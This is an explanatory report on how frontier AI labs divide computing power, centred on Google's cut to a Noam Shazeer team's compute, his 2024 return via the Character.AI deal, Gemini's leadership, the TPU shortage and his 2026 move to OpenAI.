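# Google's cut to a Noam Shazeer team's computing power and his move to OpenAI

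## How an AI laboratory divides its computing power

Noam Shazeer is a computer scientist who co-led the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. He also co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. On 17 June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and a group of his researchers back from a start-up, according to The Standard's *Google Gemini co lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO bound OpenAI*. Shortly before he left, Shazeer sent one of his teams a note saying that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, October 2026).

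People in the industry call computing power "compute", meaning the chip time available for training, testing and running AI models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier laboratories, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Their staff can nearly always think of uses for more chips than they have, so somebody has to decide how much chip time each team or use gets and for how long, which is called compute allocation.

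### The competing uses

The use the public sees is serving, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Demand rises with the number of users and how much each asks, and a laboratory that can't meet it can lose business quickly. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic's service for developers was available 98.95% of the time in spring 2026, against an industry norm of 99.99%, and that business customers were leaving for OpenAI as a result. Over a 720-hour month, that is about seven and a half hours of outage instead of about four minutes.

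Some companies also rent chips to cloud customers, including rival laboratories. Google designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it uses itself and supplies to outsiders. It expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. That share also covers running Gemini for Google's own business subscribers, so not all of it goes to outside firms.

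Building a new model starts with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. A big pre-training run occupies a block of connected chips for months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip, for 90 to 165 days.

The stages after pre-training are called post-training. Engineers fine-tune the model on specialised material such as legal documents or computer code, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. These stages use chips that could otherwise go to pre-training, and researchers disagree about how to divide them. Ioannis Antonoglou felt that Google DeepMind was giving post-training too little compute, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. He left in 2024 to co-found the start-up ReflectionAI.

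Research experiments are training runs that test an idea and do not produce a model for release. Many are part of architecture research, which is work on a model's basic design, such as how its layers are built and how its attention mechanism (the part that relates each word to the others) works. Experiments bring in no revenue, and any benefit may only appear in a model released a year later.

The same chip can do most of these jobs, but switching between them is not always simple. A large training run needs thousands of chips wired together at one site, while serving can spread over many sites. Companies still move capacity between uses. The Decoder reported that OpenAI shut down its video app Sora in 2026 to free computing power for coding and business products.

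### Why more chips do not arrive quickly

Nvidia and Google design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to a few specialised firms, whose most advanced factories take years to build. The finished chips then need a data centre with enough electricity to run them. In 2019, the developer Digital Realty applied to build a data centre in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters. About six years later, the building was still empty and waiting for full power.

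Installation takes time too. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of its hardware and the first income from it. By the end of the year, it had shortened this to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The equivalent of about 16 million of those was running by then if installation lags sales by one quarter, or about 12 million if it lags by two.

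Much of the capacity already in operation is reserved. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) explains that when OpenAI or Anthropic signs a partnership with a data-centre company, it is buying reserved chip capacity, networking and storage. Other customers also hold reservations, often for years. New deals add capacity slowly, and the expansions that Anthropic signed with Amazon and Google in April 2026 deliver theirs over several years. Prices rose as the market tightened. Epoch AI put the rise in the hourly price of AI chips at about 30% in the first months of 2026, and an index that The Decoder cited put it at 48%.

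A laboratory's total computing power can grow quickly. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more with each watt, its computing power grew about seventeenfold over those two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A rich company can also rent more. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. But such deals need a chief executive's involvement and a great deal of money. The head of a research team is concerned with the next month or quarter, when the total hardly changes, so if one team gets 3,000 more chips, others have to give them up.

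### What a test costs

A short formula gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a language model:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations used to train the model. N is the number of parameters (the values inside the model that training adjusts) that the model uses to process each token. A token is a word or a piece of one. D is the number of tokens in the training data.

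The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or four, because the computer must calculate the effects of both each layer's weights and its inputs. *CWM* (2025) sets out this derivation, and the estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

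The formula is only approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a usual range of 5 to 8 for the constant and takes 6 as its baseline. N counts only active parameters, so it is much smaller than the full size of the many current models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The formula also omits part of the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text being processed. *CWM* puts this extra computation at 6SdL operations per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d the width of the model and L the number of layers. In a standard Transformer N is about 12Ld², so the extra computation is about S/(12d) times the 6N operations that the formula counts per token. For a model with a width of 4,096, this adds about a sixth at 8,192 tokens and more than two and a half times the original amount at 131,072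 tokens, so research on attention over long texts needs especially large amounts of computing power.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher tests a new design by training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 1.2 × 10²² operations. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the test takes 30 million chip-seconds, or about 8,300 chip-hours. A test with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens takes a hundred times as many operations and about 830,000 chip-hours.

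| | 5,000 chips | 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours in a 720-hour month | 3.6 million | 1.44 million |
| Small tests per month | about 430 | about 170 |
| Time for one large test, using every chip | about 7 days | about 17 days |
| Small tests left in a month with one large test | about 330 | about 70 |

The last row would worry a research lead. Going from 5,000 chips to 2,000 is a cut of 60%, but if the team must still finish one large test a month, the computing power left for small tests falls by nearly 80%, because the large test uses as many chip-hours as before. Each large test also takes seventeen days instead of seven. Researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next, so they could complete only one in a month instead of four.

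The example also assumes a speed that is a little too high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of an Nvidia chip's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At those rates, the large test on 2,000 chips would take between 20 and 47 days. At the example's original speed and their assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the small test would cost about $12,500 to $25,000 and the large one about $1.25 million to $2.5 million.

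### Why architecture research needs large tests

A design that scores better in a small model can turn out worse in a large one, so researchers can't do all their work with small tests, even though these use much less computing power. Researchers usually compare designs by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as training compute grows, but the curves for two designs can cross.

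In another invented example, design A has a loss of 3.00 at 10²⁰ operations and design B has a loss of 3.06. A's loss falls by 6% with each tenfold increase in compute, and B's by 7%. At 10²¹ operations A is still ahead, 2.82 to 2.85. At 10²², roughly the size of the small test above, both are at 2.65, and any remaining difference is too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. At 10²⁴, close to the size of the large test, B is clearly ahead, 2.29 to 2.34. A team with only enough compute for the first two sizes would pick A, even though B is better at the size the company wants to build. Other faults may not show up in small runs at all. Training can become unstable as models grow, and a design that runs well on a few dozen chips can slow down badly when thousands have to exchange data.

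Laboratories routinely fit a curve to many small runs and project it upwards to predict how a design will perform at larger scale, which saves a lot of compute. But the projection is most reliable when the designs differ widely, and architecture research often depends on differences of a percent or two. The comparison also has to be fair. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) notes that researchers often compare methods under different data, training procedures and compute budgets, which leaves it unclear which method is better. A fair comparison can take extra compute, since a new design may need its own learning rate and other training settings. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the search for good settings used about as much compute as an experiment to fit the scaling curve. Projection therefore reduces the number of large tests, but some are still needed,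 along with many small ones.

Denain and Wu argue that a laboratory at the frontier must spend heavily to find out which of many plausible ideas work at scale, while a laboratory behind it can in theory copy what already worked.

### How much goes to experiments

Laboratories rarely publish how they divide their compute. In the best-known estimate, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Only about 10% of the $5 billion went to the final training runs for models it released. The other $4.5 billion, about two thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending, paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that it never released.

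These figures are based on press accounts of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. Epoch AI also had to guess the period over which OpenAI was spreading its research costs. The figures measure spending, which probably overstates the experiments' share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often when the work involves short runs, failed jobs and debugging than during one long run.

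Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026. The error bars are wide, and both companies are far smaller than OpenAI. Over the periods studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Even so, final runs were a minority of the spending at both companies, as they were at OpenAI.

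If the large frontier laboratories divide their computing power in a similar way, experiments are the obvious place to find chips quickly. Interrupting serving loses customers, and stopping a final training run halfway delays a product and leaves a huge block of hardware idle. Cutting a research team's share causes no loss that shows up in the next quarter's accounts.

Serving has since taken a larger share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the company split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving and research and development. An earlier Epoch AI projection still had OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The newer estimate does not separate experiments from final training runs.

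## Shazeer's first departure and his return to Google, 2000 to 2024

Shazeer joined Google in 2000, when it had only a few hundred employees. His first big task was to improve how the search engine corrected misspelled queries. Early on he asked the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, for access to thousands of computer chips, according to OODA Loop's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit*, a summary of a September 2024 Wall Street Journal report. Much of his best-known later research, at the AI unit Google Brain, was about getting more out of each chip, and it also made using many more chips practical.

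### How the Transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a system for translation. The eight authors listed their names in random order and described their contributions as equal. Shazeer proposed the model's form of attention, running several attention calculations in parallel, and a way of marking each word's position.

Most earlier language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one position at a time. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a chip can't work on the whole text at once. The Transformer processes all positions in parallel during training.

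The model splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the basic version). It adds a code for the token's position. An attention layer then computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token, which gives each one a score for relevance. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values. As a formula:

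Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. Softmax turns scores into weights, and d_k is the length of each key. Dividing the scores by the square root of d_k stops them from growing so large that training slows down.

Suppose the model is processing "it" in "the glass fell off the table and it broke". After the division, "glass" has a score of 2, "table" 1 and "fell" 0. If these were the only words, softmax would give them weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new vector for "it" would mostly carry information from "glass".

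Each layer of the basic Transformer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head learns its own queries, keys and values, so different heads can pick up different relations between words. A small ordinary network then processes each token's vector separately. The model repeats these steps through a stack of layers, then outputs a probability for every possible next token.

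The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips and scored 41.8 on a standard English-to-French test. The best earlier system scored 41.3, but it combined several models and took about fifty times as much computation. The Transformer's training run took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is tiny by current standards. The small test in the previous section's example takes about 500 times as many. But because the design spreads work efficiently over many chips, laboratories could keep making their models larger, and they wanted more chips to do so.

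### Two designs that save compute

In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through all the layers in full, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation. Shazeer had already worked on breaking this link. A few months before the Transformer paper, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, presented the sparsely gated mixture of experts. It replaces part of the model with a large number of small networks, the "experts", and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The output is

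y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert number i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that the router gives to it. The router keeps the few highest weights and sets all the others to zero, so the computer can skip those experts entirely. One of the team's models beat the best published result on a language test with only 6% of the computation, when both had gone through the training data ten times. It had about 4.3 billion parameters in its main layers, against 151 million in the earlier model.

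The router tended to send nearly everything to the same few experts, because the experts it chose more often trained faster and were then chosen even more. The team added a penalty for uneven use. They also wrote that they wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, and that this should be possible "by adding more hardware".

The 2017 paper had assumed that a router could learn only if it sent each token to at least two experts. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) showed in *Switch Transformers* that one was enough. Their models pre-trained up to seven times as fast as comparable standard models on the same computing resources, and they scaled the design up to a trillion parameters. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, N is the number of parameters active for each token, which stays about the same as the total number rises. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have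 to hold every expert. A very large model therefore needs many chips even though each token uses only a small part of it.

Shazeer's single-author paper *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) presented multi-query attention, which saves compute in serving. A Transformer generates its answer one token at a time, and for each new token, every attention head needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The chip has to read these from memory again at every step, and because it calculates much faster than it reads memory, it can spend most of this time waiting. In multi-query attention, the heads keep separate queries but share a single set of keys and values, so a model with eight heads has an eighth as much to read. In Shazeer's translation test, the decoder's time per token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, with a slight loss of quality.

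*GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a compromise in which groups of heads share keys and values. It came close to the original design in quality and to multi-query attention in speed. Converting an existing model took 5% of its original pre-training compute.

Savings like these are valuable to a company with as many users as Google, because chips no longer needed for serving can be used for other work. The early experiments also needed little compute. Each of Shazeer's translation models in 2019 trained in about two hours on 32 TPU cores. Testing the same kind of idea for a frontier model today takes far more compute.

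### Meena and the departure in 2021

Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube, started building a chatbot, Meena, as a side project. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, is the main source for the project's history. It relies partly on anonymous sources.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) was the first public description of Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested.

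Shazeer is not listed as an author on the Meena paper, and according to Fox Business he joined the project later, when the team renamed it LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. Some later accounts, such as Outlook Business' *Noam Shazeer leaves Google to join OpenAI*, nevertheless credit him with developing Meena.

The team had wanted to release Meena, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020. Their worry had a recent precedent, as Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler. A Google spokesman said that the company had reviewed its chatbot many times and held it back for various reasons, and that there was a big gap between a research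 prototype and a product safe for daily use.

From 2020 Shazeer and De Freitas also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. In May 2021 chief executive Sundar Pichai showed two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* describes the chatbot as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. That is hard to judge because the public could not try it at the time.

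Pichai personally asked the two men to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated their start-up, Character.AI, that November. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". *New AI deal*, an August 2024 New York Times article by Griffith and Metz, also reported the two founders' complaint that Google moved too slowly. Neither account mentions a shortage of chips as a reason for the first departure.

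### A start-up that had to buy its own compute

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Visitors aged 18 to 24 made up about 60% of its web traffic, according to *Noam Shazeer returns to Google to co-lead Gemini AI project*, a Reuters report published by CTech.

The founders wanted to do everything themselves, from pre-training the models to running the app. This was expensive for a company without its own chips. Character.AI raised $193 million in total, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. The $193 million would have paid for about two weeks of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending that year.

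In November 2023 Reuters reported that Google was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Character.AI. By the following summer, larger rivals were moving into its market and its early lead had shrunk, Huang reported for The Information. When the founders left, the company said it would make greater use of other companies' models "alongside our own" because many more pre-trained models had become available since it started, according to the announcement reproduced by Willison (2024). Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later told the Financial Times that it had largely given up competing with better-funded companies to build large language models, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*.

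### What Google bought in August 2024

Character.AI announced on 2 August 2024 that Google would take a non-exclusive licence to its language-model technology and that both founders would return to Google (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. Microsoft had made a similar deal with the start-up Inflection that March, and Amazon had made one with Adept in June. People who had worked on such deals told Griffith and Metz that the large companies wanted to avoid the scrutiny regulators give acquisitions.

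The licence let Google use the technology but did not stop Character.AI from licensing it to others. Thirty of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees, all from the research team, also moved to Google with the founders to work on Gemini, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

The price of the deal comes from anonymous sources. The usual figure is the Wall Street Journal's, about $2.7 billion, but two people with knowledge of the deal told Griffith and Metz that it was $3 billion, including about $2.5 billion to buy out Character.AI's shareholders. The company's leaders told staff that investors would receive about $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the 2023 price, according to a report in The Information that Siegler quotes in *The Excuses Change, the Hackquisitions Remain the Same*.

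Shazeer was one of the largest shareholders. The two people put his stake at 30% to 40% and his expected proceeds at $750 million to $1 billion, which is that share of $2.5 billion. The Wall Street Journal's source said only that he had made hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody has published an official figure.

Google said the payment was for the licence, but according to OODA Loop, people inside the company widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who thought the company had been too timid about releasing AI products, played a key part in bringing him back, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Google's public statement singled out Shazeer as "a preeminent researcher in machine learning", CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* reported. Christopher Manning, who directed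 Stanford's AI laboratory, agreed that Shazeer was a great researcher but wondered, "Is he 20 times as good as other people?"

If the licence was worth little, the price comes to more than $80 million for each of the 32 people who moved, although most of the money went to shareholders, including investors who never worked for Google. Later events suggest that the start-up was worth much less without its founders. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, according to *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026). That is less than 1% of what Google reportedly paid, but it covers only some assets, and the sale came two years after much of the research team left. Disney had also hired the company's chief executive and many of its technical staff shortly before the sale.

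The deal also drew Google into lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots. Families in several states sued both companies over harm to teenagers who had used them, including the death of a 14-year-old boy. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

### What the deal could not secure

The agreement required Shazeer to return to work at Google, according to Quartz, which cites Reuters. If it set a minimum stay, the length is not public. Companies often encourage people to stay by spreading their pay over several years or offering a retention bonus. Griffith and Metz reported that Amazon offered a $100 million retention bonus to the Adept employees who joined it, but they describe no such payment in the Character.AI deal. Google may well have agreed to one with Shazeer privately.

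The only dated condition that became public concerns Character.AI's employees. Their unvested stock options would continue to vest at a guaranteed $88 a share until the end of July 2026, and the licence fee would fund the payouts. After that, the options could still vest, but without the guaranteed payout. The guarantee was due to end about six weeks after Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI, but nothing published connects that date to his own terms. Since the deal bought out shareholders in 2024, most of his reported gain probably did not depend on his staying until July 2026.

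A retention payment can only make leaving more expensive, and Shazeer, who had just made several hundred million dollars, was harder to hold with money than most employees. Google could also offer him enough compute to work on frontier models, which Character.AI could not afford. Griffith and Metz describe this as part of the appeal of such deals for founders, who can continue their work with a large company's resources without worrying about making money themselves.

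Later in August 2024 Google told its staff that Shazeer would be a technical lead of Gemini, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. Shazeer replied by email that he and his colleagues were thrilled to join "the best team on earth".

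## Shared control of Gemini and the shortage of chips, 2023 to May 2026

The Gemini project that Shazeer joined in August 2024 had grown out of a merger. Until April 2023, Google Brain and DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, were Google's two large AI laboratories. Both were building general-purpose models, each with its own share of Google's chips. On 20 April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pichai announced that the two would merge into a single unit, Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Pichai and Hassabis justified the merger partly by computing power, promising in *Google DeepMind* faster progress from one team "backed by the computational resources of Google". Hassabis (2023) told his staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the merger would bring their talent together with computing power and infrastructure.

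Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, had argued for pooling in a half-page memo. In a May 2026 conversation, which The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he recalled thinking it silly that Google was splitting its best ideas and its compute among teams that barely worked together. Shazeer, who was running Character.AI at the time of the merger, agreed that one unified team was much better than "five small, fragmented ones". If five teams each have enough chips for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, together they can carry out one run of 5 × 10²⁴. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, that is enough to train a model with about 2.2 times as many active parameters on about 2.2 times as much data.

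Pooling also changed how individual researchers got chips. At Brain, each researcher received credits to spend in an internal market where the price of chips rose and fell with demand, according to *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Teammates combined their credits, or used those of a colleague who was asleep or on holiday. The process could be simpler in Brain's early years. Oriol Vinyals, who joined around 2012, recalled that when his project with Dean ran out of processors, Dean would double their capacity by changing a number on an internal site.

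DeepMind had a more top-down structure. The merged laboratory kept a pool of compute for individual researchers, but less was available whenever Google was training a large model. According to Andrew Dai, then a researcher there, one such run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

### Who could decide where the chips went

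With the merger, Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and would no longer oversee large teams, according to two people cited in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023). He and Vinyals were Gemini's original technical co-leads. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind as a researcher in 2012 and later became its chief technology officer, led a new Scientific Board that oversaw the direction of research.

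In the May 2026 conversation, Kavukcuoglu described how the four divided the work. Dean concentrated on hardware and Shazeer on model design. Vinyals had moved from models towards agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Kavukcuoglu looked after Gemini's overall direction, its use in Google's products and its efficiency. Model design includes architecture research, so Shazeer had a strong interest in the size of the research pool.

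Dean said that people on Gemini ran small experiments and presented the results, and that the group then tried combining the promising ideas. Kavukcuoglu could not recall any significant conflict among the co-leads. But Google recorded the conversation to mark a product launch, an unlikely setting for discussing conflict.

By then Kavukcuoglu had gained more formal authority than the other three. In June 2025 Pichai also made him chief AI architect, to get Google's models into its products faster, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. He reported to Pichai in that role and still reported to Hassabis as chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He also moved from London to California.

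What followed is known mainly from anonymous sources. Cai's August 2026 Reuters article, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, drew on interviews with seven people. Five said Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year earlier. Four said some other DeepMind leaders had lost influence as he became the central figure on Gemini. One said he had been DeepMind's main contact with Google Cloud even before he moved. Two said Hassabis had passed management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after starting the project in 2023.

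Sergey Brin no longer had an executive title, but he still influenced where resources went. One person told Cai that Brin used his standing as Google's co-founder to push resources towards particular areas, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve without human help. At a town hall in April 2026, he urged hundreds of employees to move faster. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an engineer who described him as "incredibly hands-on". Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's involvement.

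Pichai was responsible for dividing computing power across the whole company. In April 2026 he said on Cheeky Pint, a podcast by the payments company Stripe, that he spent an hour a week on compute and could see how much each project and team was using. Google plans ahead for the needs of its cloud business and its own teams, partly by signing long-term contracts with customers. "Anything we commit to a customer is sacrosanct," he said. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, Kurian described regular meetings at which executives balance competing priorities.

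Google allocates capacity years in advance, but its priorities can change with little notice, according to a CNBC source cited in The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. If customers' contracts are fixed, Google has to make any sudden change within its own teams' share. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that customers hold half of the chips, and serving and research hold a quarter each. If supply is 5% smaller than planned and Google protects customers and serving, research loses a fifth of its chips.

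An engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to poor performance with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Google has not published its rules for moving chips between Gemini teams, so it is unclear how much the title of co-lead protected Shazeer.

### How short Google was

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its capital spending from about $30 billion a year to a planned $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, Pichai said on Cheeky Pint. By July it was on track to spend $190 billion, and its free cash flow had turned negative, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Half of the spending was for Google Cloud, Pichai said at the unit's annual conference in April.

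Google Cloud was selling capacity faster than Google could build it. Its backlog of contracted work not yet counted as revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $460 billion, about two and a half times the capital spending planned for the year. In the second quarter, the unit's revenue was 82% higher than a year earlier.

Google also needed more chips for its own models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, told staff in November 2025 that the company had to double its serving capacity. Kurian said in April that Gemini was producing 16 billion tokens a minute, up from 10 billion in December or January. Growth of 60% in about four months would use up a lot of new capacity, although efficiency improvements can absorb some of that growth.

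When Alphabet reported its first-quarter results, Pichai said, "We are compute constrained in the near term." On the podcast, he had named the supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories make chips, as a fundamental limit, and had also mentioned memory, building permits and a lack of electricians. He did not expect the leading memory manufacturers to raise output dramatically in the short term.

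### The chips promised to Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini, is the largest known outside customer for TPUs. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* describes a deal that includes up to one million seventh-generation TPUs and five gigawatts of capacity over five years. Google also agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. A separate arrangement through the chip company Broadcom covers 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, on top of one gigawatt in 2026. The 3.5 gigawatts is nearly double what all of OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025.

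Adding these figures together could count some chips twice. The five-gigawatt commitment probably covers later chips as well as the million, because it would otherwise allow 5 kilowatts for each chip, well above what a current AI chip needs even with its share of cooling and networking.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, signed its own deal for TPUs in early 2026. The Information lists Meta, Google and Anthropic among the top users of the chips. Meta and Anthropic both compete with Google in developing AI models.

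Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. This does not include the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents from Google Cloud, or the many hundreds of thousands more that Anthropic and Meta have agreed to rent. The article appeared in the newsletter of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells such estimates, and it repeatedly refers readers to the firm's paid models for the details.

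Some of the firm's other numbers are consistent with the reported deals. The firm puts the backlog for complete TPU systems at more than $150 billion and their price at about $35 billion per gigawatt. That implies a little over four gigawatts, in the same range as the 3.5 gigawatts in the Broadcom arrangement.

The 20% estimate covers shipments starting in July 2026, after Shazeer had announced his departure, so they can't have caused the shortage researchers complained about that spring. The chips Anthropic was already renting could have contributed to it. The future sales meant DeepMind would receive a smaller share of the new supply than it might have hoped for.

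### Researchers in line for chips

On 18 May 2026, a month before Shazeer announced his move, Bloomberg reported that Google's own AI researchers had to wait for computing resources. Current and former employees said that the people who could get enough were mainly those working on high-priority projects, such as improving Gemini. Some felt they were losing out to paying customers.

In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Gemini could not tell, and neither could competing models. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google. He left and founded a start-up, Elorian, to work on the problem. He said that those who stayed and wanted more chips often chose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini.

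Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, described a similar pressure. Researchers who joined the big training run got compute, better chances of promotion and a share of the glory. "You won't have any accelerators if you don't", he said, referring to AI chips.

Google also used compute to try to keep people. It offered Anna Goldie more chips when she was planning to leave DeepMind. She left anyway and founded Ricursive Intelligence with Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked with Shazeer on the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper. The start-up raised $335 million. Goldie said it had found about as much computing power as Google had offered her to stay, but would not say how much. She said she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

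These first-hand accounts from named people are stronger evidence than most of what is known about compute inside Google. But those people had already left Google, and most had founded start-ups and needed to persuade customers, investors and future employees that a small company was a better place to work. Google replied that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for weighing the needs of customers and users against long-term research.

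The specific cases in The Star's text mostly concern priorities within Google, so they give less support than some headlines suggest to The Next Web's explanation that Google's sales of TPUs caused the queue. Dai thought the race to build the best coding model made experimental projects hard to justify. One of Google's own training runs caused the pause in 2024. Ioannis Antonoglou, who wanted more compute for post-training, was arguing about how to divide the chips within Gemini. If Google had sold fewer TPUs, it would have had more to distribute, but its leaders might still have given the extra ones to the next big model.

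The shortage also forced Google Cloud to turn down deals with outside customers and caused tension inside the company, two people told The Information. To relieve the shortage, Google was working on a chip, informally called Frozen v2, with part of Gemini's design built into the hardware. Employees on the project expected it to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPU. Such a chip would help with serving models but would be of little use for testing new architectures, because its circuits would suit an existing design.

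### How coding fell behind

Coding was a commercial priority for the whole industry, but two of Cai's sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for it and other critical areas. Google declined to comment. The sources did not say which leaders disagreed or what position Shazeer took.

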